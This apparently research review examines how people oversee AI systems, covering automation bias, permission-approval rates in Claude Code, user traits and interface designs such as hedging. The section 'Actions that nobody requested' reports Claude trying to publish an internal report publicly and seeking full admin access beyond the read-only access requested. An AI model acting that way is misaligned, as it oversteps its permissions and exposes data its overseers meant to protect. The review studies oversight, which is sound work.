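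Participants readily identified defects when a failed check pointed to them, and this seemed to make them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With such small numbers, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The pattern fits earlier interviews, in which one person described how they stopped examining an AI system's work after deciding that it was doing a good job, and another described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

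Approving each action separately should give people more control, but it also produces many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission, such as to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. People may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found an error.

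Anthropic had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If we combine the 13.6% with the 3% of ordinary requests that real users reject, and count refusing as "yes", we get a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.8 and a c (response bias) of about +1.5. This estimate is rough because it mixes two groups of people. It suggests that overseers can to some extent tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but are so inclined to approve that they refuse few of either.

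The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files, because nothing of theirs was at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also published the study to support a new product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The study does not include the number of harmless commands the check would have blocked in that test, which a fair comparison would need. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing individual approvals with this check by default, so many users will now approve far fewer actions themselves.

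Many users no longer approve each action an agent takes. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an earlier study by the company, reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Or they may interrupt more because an agent that works without pauses gives them more to interrupt. Few people will watch closely for 45 minutes, yet the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, sometime between September 2025 and February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere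 else*.

Employers could pay people to check more carefully. But in work described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that more reliable AI makes reviewers harder and more expensive to motivate. For example, suppose a check always finds any error, and a reviewer will check a document only for an expected reward of $2. A bonus of $20 per error found is enough if one document in ten is wrong, but the bonus has to be $2,000 if only one in 1,000 is wrong.

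### Actions that nobody requested

The harm from failing to see an agent is clearer when the system can act. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both attempts.

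Whether or not Claude has goals, its behaviour in these cases was directed at finishing a task, and it found a route the user had probably not considered. Perceiving an agent could make people better overseers for this kind of failure, because they are more likely to wonder what Claude will try next when an upload fails. Someone who thinks of it as a tool might expect the attempt to end in an error message, as it would with an ordinary program.

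There is little direct evidence that presenting AI as a colleague weakens checks on its work. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science students who knew chatbots well but had little experience with AI agents. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. Emailing a professor was the task on which they trusted it least (3.1 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). Students often regretted letting the agent act without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret".

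The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent did not obviously exceed its instructions. The students seem to have expected to read a draft first, as they would have with a chatbot. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Nadine Sarter and David Woods on a similar problem among airline pilots, who were surprised when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. A study with 20 students and one email cannot show that people with a tool-like view of AI watch it less closely. Testing that would require an experiment that changes how people think of the same system, lets it take an action they did not request, and records whether they notice in time to stop it.

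A manager may check ALEX-3's work less because the system seems responsible for it, while a user who does not think Claude can take the initiative may be unprepared when it does. These risks come from different beliefs, so an organisation could tell staff to expect initiative from an AI system and still make one of them answerable for what it does. Wiles recommends making a particular person responsible for each AI agent, but the experiment did not test whether this makes people check more carefully.

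### What EU law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it. Companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

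These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

People can be aware of automation bias and still be affected by it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, so those who had missed a hidden defect could find out. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before seeing their results and 18 of 35 afterwards, though practice may explain some of the improvement. They remained about as confident as before, including when they were wrong.

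Much of the work in these studies would probably fall outside Article 14. An AI system that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but one that drafts a budget or edits a program usually is not, so the employer largely decides how carefully people check its work.

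## Which users misjudge chat assistants most?

Nobody has yet shown that one kind of person reliably misjudges chat assistants more than others. Researchers know something about who finds an assistant humanlike and a little about who follows its advice, but they have seldom checked whether people who follow more advice also follow more incorrect advice. This makes it hard for an organisation to decide who should oversee an AI system. Knowledge of the subject, confidence and familiarity with AI are plausible qualifications, but the evidence for each is weak or mixed.

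### Two questions about the same user

A trait that predicts how humanlike users find an assistant need not predict how readily they believe it. A user can find an assistant very humanlike and still check everything it writes, while another may believe it because they see it as little more than a calculator. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who credited ChatGPT with more consciousness took no more of its advice.

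| Trait | Sees more of a person in the assistant? | Accepts more wrong answers, or rejects more right ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Yes for gadgets and pets; little evidence for chat assistants | No evidence |
| Age | Highest in middle age, in one study | No evidence |
| Country | Large differences, in one study | No evidence |
| Frequent use of AI | Mixed | No evidence; no clear link with following advice in general |
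| Knowledge of the subject (self-rated) | Slightly more, in one study | No clear protection against persuasion |
| Health literacy | No evidence | No detectable effect among 57 people |
| AI literacy | No evidence | Unclear; self-ratings and tests point in opposite directions |
| Need for cognition (enjoying hard thinking) | In theory less; no evidence for chat assistants | Harder to persuade, possibly of right answers too |
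| Propensity to trust technology | No evidence | Mixed results on following advice in general |
| Confidence in one's own answer | No evidence | Better at keeping right answers, slightly worse at giving up wrong ones |

Only the last column covers mistakes that can be scored. There is no correct rating of how humanlike GPT-4o is, so a Brazilian who finds it more humanlike than a German does is not necessarily wrong.

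### Why some people see more of a person

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published the best-known theory of who anthropomorphises. Everyone knows from the inside what it is like to be a person, so this is often the first knowledge that comes to mind when people meet something unfamiliar. Unlike HADD, this explanation does not depend on predators. People correct their first impression only if they know something else about the thing and make the effort to use it. Someone who doesn't understand how a language model predicts text may therefore have only people to compare it with.

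Two motives also affect how humanlike things seem. The first is the need to understand and predict what is around us, and treating a thing as if it had intentions is a quick way to do so. In later work by Waytz and others, people whose computers broke down more often were more inclined to say the computer had a mind of its own. The second is the need for company, which people who lack human contact look for elsewhere.

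The theory also makes predictions about personality. People who enjoy hard thinking should anthropomorphise less, because they are more likely to correct their first impression. Lonely people and people with a strong desire for control should anthropomorphise more. In the laboratory, supernatural belief had no dependable link with false detections, although HADD would predict one.

In 2010, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire. It has 15 scored questions, five each about animals, natural things and technology, such as to what extent the average robot has consciousness or a tree has a mind of its own. People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). Another 15 questions, about qualities such as durability, check whether someone gives everything high marks. People with high scores said they would trust technology more with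 important decisions, but this finding is based on what they said they would do.

The questionnaire has two drawbacks for research on chat assistants. It predates them, and a person who rejects the idea that a television has feelings may respond quite differently to something that answers questions. It also counts every attribution of mental qualities as anthropomorphism, including attributing emotions to cheetahs, which may well have them. A high score can therefore reflect a person's views about animals as much as a tendency to misjudge machines.

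Epley and colleagues tested the prediction about loneliness in 2008. Lonelier people gave more humanlike descriptions of gadgets such as an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner, and people whom the researchers had made to feel lonely saw more humanlike qualities in their pets. A larger replication by Jennifer Bartz and colleagues in 2016 found the link with loneliness again, but anxiety about close relationships was a stronger predictor. None of these studies involved anything that could hold a conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who ran the largest cross-country study of chatbots, left loneliness to future research. Even if lonely users do see more of a person in an assistant, that wouldn't show that they believe more of what it tells them.

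### Age, country and experience

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study of GPT-4o, ratings of human-likeness rose with age and then fell. The published coefficients put the peak at about age 48, but because they are rounded, it could be anywhere from the mid-forties to the early fifties. On the five-point scale, predicted ratings are about half a point below the peak at age 20 and about 0.3 points below it at age 70. The decline at older ages doesn't fit the common idea that the oldest users are the most easily taken in. It also doesn't fit a simple novelty effect, which should make ratings rise steadily with age if younger people are more used to such systems. Men and women gave similar ratings.

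The differences between countries were larger. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 on average, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. However, the researchers found these two groups in the data rather than predicting them, and sorting countries by their scores will always produce some gap. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally less similar to the US (a correlation of 0.52), but with only ten countries this could easily be chance.

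People in some countries also choose high ratings more often, whatever the question. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by comparing two chatbots within each country. People in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the warm, named chatbot more humanlike than the plain one, but there was no reliable difference in Egypt, India or Japan. Germany and the United States had been in the low-scoring group, and Egypt and India in the high-scoring group. So people who already find chatbots humanlike don't necessarily respond most to humanlike design. However, the study had about 100 people per version in each country, so it could have missed moderate effects.

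The evidence on frequency of use is mixed, but the studies measured different things. In the ten-country study, frequency of use made no difference to human-likeness ratings. Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with language models attributed more consciousness to them.

### A financial adviser called David

People who know a subject ought to be better at judging an assistant's advice on it, whatever they think of its manner. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people, most of them in the US, an investment recommendation from a simulated chatbot. Some saw an adviser called "David", with a photograph and a friendly style, while others saw one with a code number, a picture of a computer and an impersonal style. Six other versions mixed these features.

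The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photograph raised them by 0.20, and the name made no difference. No feature or combination of features had a detectable effect on how much people trusted the adviser.

Reani and colleagues then examined how participants' ratings were related. People who found the adviser more humanlike also trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in following the recommendation. The table shows how this varied with self-reported knowledge of finance. "Little" and "a lot" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, and each figure is the change associated with a one-point increase in perceived human-likeness.

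| | Little financial knowledge | A lot of financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Perceived risk, by way of that trust | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Perceived risk, directly | +0.04 (could be chance) | +0.16 |

In the paper's abstract, the path through trust is positive for knowledgeable people, but the estimate in the results is negative for both groups. In the sum of the last two rows, which leaves out a smaller path through emotional trust, a humanlike adviser was associated with slightly lower perceived risk for novices and slightly higher perceived risk for more knowledgeable people.

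The evidence that knowledge protects people against a friendly manner is weak. People who claimed more financial knowledge also found the chatbot more humanlike (a correlation of 0.26) and felt more emotional trust in it (0.33). They may simply have given higher ratings on every scale, including the one for their own knowledge. Allowing for the difference that knowledge made also raised the explained share of variation in competence trust only slightly, from 16.3% to 16.8%.

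The bigger limitation is that nobody invested anything, and participants could not be right or wrong about the recommendation. Seeing more risk would help people avoid a bad investment but could also put them off a good one. The experiment therefore offers evidence on who sees a chat assistant as a person and how they feel about it, but does not show who makes worse decisions.

### Coffee and health literacy

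Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, did record what people accepted. In July 2025, 57 people in Europe read a conversation about coffee and heart health, which the researchers had generated with GPT-4o and then edited. The assistant wrote formally and quoted statistics for one group, and was chatty and used emojis and jokes for the other. One of the assistant's three replies contained an error, and each reply came with two links to accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions for a small bonus.

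Two thirds of the participants opened no links. People with the friendly assistant returned to the source pages more often, but the persona alone did not reliably change how many different links people opened. Its effect seemed to depend on health literacy, measured by asking how easy people find tasks such as using a doctor's information to make decisions. People with high health literacy opened more links when the assistant was friendly, while those with low health literacy opened more when it was scientific. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy may have found the scientific replies hard to follow and looked for help. This group also saw more risk in the scientific assistant than in the friendly one (9.1 against 8.1, on a scale from 3 to 15).

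The evidence for these patterns is too weak to rely on. The researchers fitted a model with 17 predictors to data from 57 people, and each health-literacy group had only 17 to 22 people, split between the two personas. Four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical method assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average, but here it was about 16 times the average, so the method probably made chance differences look reliable.

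Neither the persona nor health literacy had a detectable effect on how often people agreed with the assistant or answered correctly. However, each participant answered only three questions, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. The questions were also an imperfect test of what people had accepted. One participant read the mistaken claim that more than 600 mg of caffeine raises the risk of heart disease, reasoned that 500 mg was close enough, and answered correctly despite accepting the claim.

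### Knowing about AI

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in the UK in which those more familiar with AI were less careful. Participants decided whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice and set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. More than half of the people who had approved the experts' budget then rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it.

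People with higher self-rated AI literacy were more likely to side with the assistant. The standardised effect was 0.18, or roughly eight or nine percentage points for each standard deviation of AI literacy. Yet they trusted the assistant's competence slightly less (−0.14). Frequent chatbot users trusted it more (0.25) but showed no clear difference in what they decided. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were also more likely to side with it (0.21), so the lower trust among people with higher AI literacy cannot explain why they sided with it more.

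It is unclear whether siding with the assistant was a mistake, because the researchers invented both the experts' opinion and the assistant's, and neither was correct. The people who knew more about AI may have been gullible, or they may have been more willing to consider a good argument from a source they didn't much admire.

AI literacy was also self-rated, as familiarity with seven AI-related items, so the scores may partly reflect confidence. Yazan and colleagues cite research using objective tests in which people who knew *less* about AI were more receptive to it. An employer who asks staff how well they understand AI might therefore select different people from one who tests them.

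*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found that information about the risks of health answers from language models brought the trust of people with low AI literacy closer to that of people with high AI literacy. Three of the ten tests involving literacy and other traits were statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, the result for trust (p = 0.033) would no longer be significant, but the one for AI literacy and people's confidence in their decisions (p = 0.001) would be. Neither outcome measured whether people chose right answers over wrong ones.

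### Enjoying hard thinking

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort, which is distinct from ability or knowledge. Jones and colleagues measured it in students whom GPT-4.5 tried to persuade of right and wrong answers. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to GPT-4.5's answer. After correction for multiple tests, it was the only one of ten traits on the questionnaire that was significantly linked to persuasion, and only when persuasion was measured by changes in confidence. The corrected result for switching answers just missed significance (p = 0.054).

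Students who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly answered more questions correctly at the start, so the ratings reflected some real knowledge, but GPT-4.5 persuaded these students about as often as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think through an argument protects people more than knowledge does. GPT-4.5's arguments were dense and fluent, and students who disliked effort could easily agree instead of working through them.

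However, the 3.9 points cover right and wrong advice together. Students who resist both equally are harder to persuade but no better at telling right advice from wrong. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which people with a high need for cognition accepted fewer incorrect recommendations. The same doubt applies to those studies unless these people also accepted as many correct recommendations as others did.

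People who enjoy thinking do not seem to use AI less. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no link between need for cognition and how often people used AI for a set of tasks, but people with a favourable attitude to AI used it more.

### Trusting easily, and being sure of oneself

Some people are more inclined than others to trust new technology. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured this propensity in 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Between June and September 2023, the dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions and then saw advice from an AI system, without any conversation. Those more inclined to trust technology trusted the system more and, through that trust, relied on it more. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less.

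The study is more informative than most because it counted both kinds of error. Doctors switched to the advice only 10% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and about 14% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These specialists strongly favoured their own judgement (a c of about +1.2), and the advice improved their accuracy by only one percentage point. In such a group, a colleague who trusts technology easily might help, because the usual mistake is to ignore good advice.

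*Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer in which 250 people classified artworks, also linked propensity to trust with trust in an AI system's advice, and that trust with reliance. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that previous studies found no link between propensity to trust and reliance. The results may differ partly because a general disposition to trust matters less once people have seen a few of a system's answers.

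In Jones and colleagues' study, confidence mainly protected answers that were already right, and did surprisingly little to stop a language model from correcting wrong ones. Overconfidence should make people reject good advice, which is the opposite error to gullibility, and participants had plenty of opportunity to make it, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But according to the researchers' model, a language model arguing for the truth would persuade 83% of people who were wrong and 50% confident, and 77% of those who were wrong and 90% confident.

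These figures describe how sure someone was about a particular question. They don't show that habitually overconfident people behave the same way. The participants also had no money at stake and may not have cared much about their answers about physics.

### What it takes to show that a trait matters

To show that a trait predicts miscalibration, researchers have to give people both right and wrong answers and test whether the trait changes the gap between the two acceptance rates. Otherwise, they could mistake wariness for better judgment. Suppose people with a high need for cognition accept 50% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, while everyone else accepts 60% and 80%. The first group accepts fewer wrong answers because it is warier, but its sensitivity is no higher (a d′ of 0.52 against 0.59).

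Testing whether chat framing affects one group of users more than another takes far more data than comparing how often the two groups accept wrong answers. If each judgement is independent, about 770 judgements of wrong answers give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%. If both groups accept 80% of right answers, it takes about 2,500 judgements to show that the gap between accepting right and wrong answers differs by those ten points. Testing whether chat framing changes that gap by ten points more for one group than for the other takes about 10,000 judgements, and Degachi and colleagues had 171. The real requirements are higher because several judgements by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people.

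The result should also be repeated in a second study, preferably with another assistant and another kind of question, because researchers often measure half a dozen traits at once and one will sometimes appear to matter by chance.

None of the traits in the table yet meets all three conditions for chat assistants. Need for cognition comes closest, because several studies link it to resisting advice, but its effect on right answers remains uncertain. The study of dermatologists scored both kinds of error, but experience and propensity to trust predicted how much advice the doctors followed overall, and the system was an image classifier. Hardly any studies have tested loneliness, age or country against wrong answers.

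A user's confidence in a particular answer is a better predictor than any of them. Jones and colleagues tested it on right and wrong advice in 677 disagreements with language models, and the advantage of true answers over false ones grew with users' confidence (p = 0.003). The analysis was exploratory and has not been independently replicated. Confidence also makes it hard to sort users into types, since the same person may be sure about probability and unsure about diving in Jamaica. Circumstances mattered in the ALEX-3 experiment too, where the managers who found fewer errors under the AI-employee label were those whose organisations already listed AI agents as staff.

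## Which interface changes help users rely on the right answers?

An interface change helps if users accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Few changes have met this standard in experiments. Many only make people more cautious about every answer, as the warning in the worked example did. This shifts response bias (c) without improving sensitivity (d′). The best results so far come from wording that expresses uncertainty and from highlighting doubtful figures. Researchers have hardly tested whether making an assistant seem less human helps.

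### Making the assistant seem less human

If users believe wrong answers because they sense an agent, an assistant that seems less human should mislead them less. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues list 28 ways to make a language model's text less human-like. They took some from earlier papers and the rest from 350 people in the US, who rewrote outputs from a range of models in July 2024. Participants removed the word "I", apologies, expressions of empathy and questions about the user's feelings, and some added a statement that the writer was an AI system. Not every edit worked. For example, one participant replaced a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 with a claim that it was a "young AI", which still implied that it had grown up.

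The researchers did not measure reliance or ask anyone else whether the edited text seemed less human. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed such edits, only five had tested whether they reduced anthropomorphism. Some of the edits could also affect reliance for other reasons. One is adding sources, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment with Theta. Another is correcting mistakes, which was included because participants thought of errors as human. But if the text has no slips or hesitation, people may think the machine is always right and rely on it more.

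Companies might lose little by making their assistants sound less human. *HumT DumT* (2025) introduces an automatic measure of human-like tone and applies it to more than 400,000 examples of what users chose or wrote. Users tended to prefer the less human-like responses. Training a model to sound less human did not reduce its performance, and people who compared the responses liked the less human-like ones because they packed in more information. The paper did not measure reliance, though, and people may check an answer less carefully when they like it more.

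An assistant can also tell users that it is an AI system. In *CompanionSim* (2026), US participants rated conversations with companion chatbots. A chatbot's statements about being an AI lowered its ratings for likability and cognitive trust (roughly, trust in its competence), but did not reliably lower its ratings for human-likeness. The reminders may therefore have made people think less of the chatbot without making it seem less like a person. Stated trust often differs from behaviour, so the lower trust ratings do not show that anyone would have rejected a wrong answer.

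*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a voice chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to offer them loads. When it disclosed that it was a chatbot, response rates fell by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond and more willing to take an order, and offset the effect of disclosure.

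Someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is a chatbot, but a driver who answers the phone may not know what is calling, so disclosure gives the driver new information. The experiment shows that disclosure can change what people do, but it provides no evidence about calibration, because a driver who hangs up has not rejected a wrong answer and may have lost a good job. It also suggests that a company could follow a disclosure rule and still recover most of the lost responses by having the chatbot say "um".

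One experiment on manner did distinguish between right and wrong answers, and its result goes against the case for plainness. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025), included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that sometimes invented answers. People with a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting the invented answers than people with a neutral one, and were also more inclined to reject answers. Politeness is only one human-like cue, but this experiment doesn't support removing all courtesy to make users more discerning.

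### Reminders required by law

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a companion chatbot as a product built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. Twelve US states have passed laws on such products, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Common themes are telling users that they are dealing with AI, protecting minors and having procedures for users in crisis.

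New York's law, as passed in 2025, requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

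The research best supports disclosure where people might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. Judges in the Finnish version of Turing's test could hardly tell ChatGPT from a person, and the truck drivers acted on the information when they got it. The case is weaker for repeating the notice to someone who already knows they are talking to a machine, especially if Macrine is right that the impression of an agent survives that knowledge. Users also can't learn from the notice whether a particular answer is right. Someone who asks about diving at Port Royal will usually leave within minutes, before a three-hour reminder is due.

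Legislators wrote these laws mainly to protect minors and people who might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A reminder could help such users, or upset them, without affecting how they judge facts. The experiments in this section do not test either possibility.

General warnings about errors have not done much to help users rely on the right answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which some medical students saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Their use of its diagnostic advice did not differ reliably from that of students who saw no notice. In another experiment they review, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements.

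New York has since gone beyond reminders with a second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026. It restricts twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions among them, and notes that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants. Adults may also get the restricted version until they prove their age. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could compare users in New York with users elsewhere, before and after that date, to see whether a less emotional assistant changes how people handle wrong answers. They would need companies' help and a way to tell which answers were wrong.

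### Admitting doubt

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment on hedges in AI answers. The researchers asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory, and let them look up anything they liked. Three groups saw answers collected that July from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. For the first group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The second group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", and the third saw no hedges. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

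People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% of those who saw no hedges. They rejected more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. People who saw impersonal hedges answered 68% correctly, which was not reliably different from the 64% for people who saw no hedges.

This is one of the few results that meet the standard, even though the hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike and so gave no clue to which were right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. Participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. But participants who saw hedges did no better than people without AI, who got 74% right and said they had searched for 93% of the questions. The hedges mostly made up for the harm done by an assistant that was wrong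 half the time.

An impersonal hedge made people reject about 15 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 12 points more of the right ones, compared with unhedged answers in the same group. If both mistakes do equal harm and these rates hold elsewhere, such a hedge is worthwhile only if at least 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. An assistant that is right 95% of the time should therefore hedge only the few answers that are about as likely to be wrong as right.

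How confident an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked people whether they would use a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. The share who chose the model's answer was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the range is so wide that hedges could greatly help users decide when to rely on an answer, if the hedges matched the model's real chance of being right. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Mark Steyvers and others in which matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

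### Is "I'm not sure" a human thing to say?

Expressing doubt can also make an assistant seem more like an agent. Participants in Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues' study often deleted words such as "maybe" because the words suggested an ability to feel doubt. Some thought even "Confidence: 100%" sounded human. Chiarella and colleagues cite a study of admissions such as "I might be wrong" that had a similar result. A designer who removes every human-like phrase will therefore also remove the hedges that prompt people to check answers, but adding hedges may make the assistant seem more like an agent.

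Kim, Liao and colleagues looked for this second effect and did not find it. Their participants rated the system's human-likeness at 3.00 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.13 with impersonal ones and 3.07 with none. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the rewriting study were told to look for human-like phrases, so they found many. Kim, Liao and colleagues' participants were trying to answer medical questions, and rated the system only at the end. These ratings may also miss a sense of human-likeness that people do not report. One participant called the AI "he", writing that when it seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

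Whether the hedge seems human may not matter for reliance. People have long experience with hesitant advisers and know to get a second opinion. An assistant could therefore seem more like an agent and still mislead people less, if the trait that makes it seem that way also gives them a reason to doubt the answer. The same familiarity could also lead people to trust an assistant too much when it sounds confident, which is why Kim, Liao and colleagues warn against first-person expressions of confidence.

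Impersonal hedges are a simple way to avoid the word "I", but the experiment was too small to tell whether that word makes a hedge more effective. People agreed with the system's answers 75% of the time with first-person hedges and 78% with impersonal ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.36) and more often attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations (21% against 7%). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

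### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Colouring parts of a long answer according to the model's confidence can show users which parts to check, which a hedge at the start does not. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people compare cars with the help of a language model and showed some of them replies coloured this way. Accuracy on the two routine tasks was high with or without the colours. On the third task, a comparison on which the model tended to make mistakes, 26% of people without colours answered correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both high and low confidence marked and 53% of those who saw only low confidence marked.

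The colours seem to have worked by prompting further questions. Between the second and third tasks, the number of people who saw the colours and asked the model a useful follow-up question rose from 5 to 15. But the large gain came from a single task, with about 40 people per version. The researchers also chose that task because the model made a mistake on it, so the experiment does not show what happens when an interface marks correct information as doubtful.

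Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They tested three ways of showing uncertainty, and none improved participants' accuracy. The study gave 192 people in the US medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no scores.

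With the shading, people agreed with the model 73% of the time instead of 67%, and they accepted more of both its right and its wrong answers. They may have assumed that the unshaded words had been checked. The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the model, but they checked its answers less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. One person saw no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information".

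Colours probably helped more in the car task because they marked figures that the user could query, whereas the shading in the medical answers marked words that the model had been less likely to choose. A model can split its probability between two synonyms and then assign a high probability to the words of a false claim, so the colour of the words may be a poor guide to whether the sentence is true. Models are also often overconfident when they are wrong, as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, so shading based on the model's own scores can miss errors.

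### Making users think first

An interface can also delay the answer until the user has thought about the question. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing. They showed people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what could replace it. A simulated AI, which had no chat interface, made suggestions that were right three times in four. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

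Among the 199 people in the analysis, those who faced one of the three obstacles followed the AI system's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest. But overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 57% and 56%, so those who faced an obstacle must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they got roughly 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for the rest. On these rough figures, the obstacles raise accuracy only if the AI is right less than about four times in five. The three obstacles also gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two.

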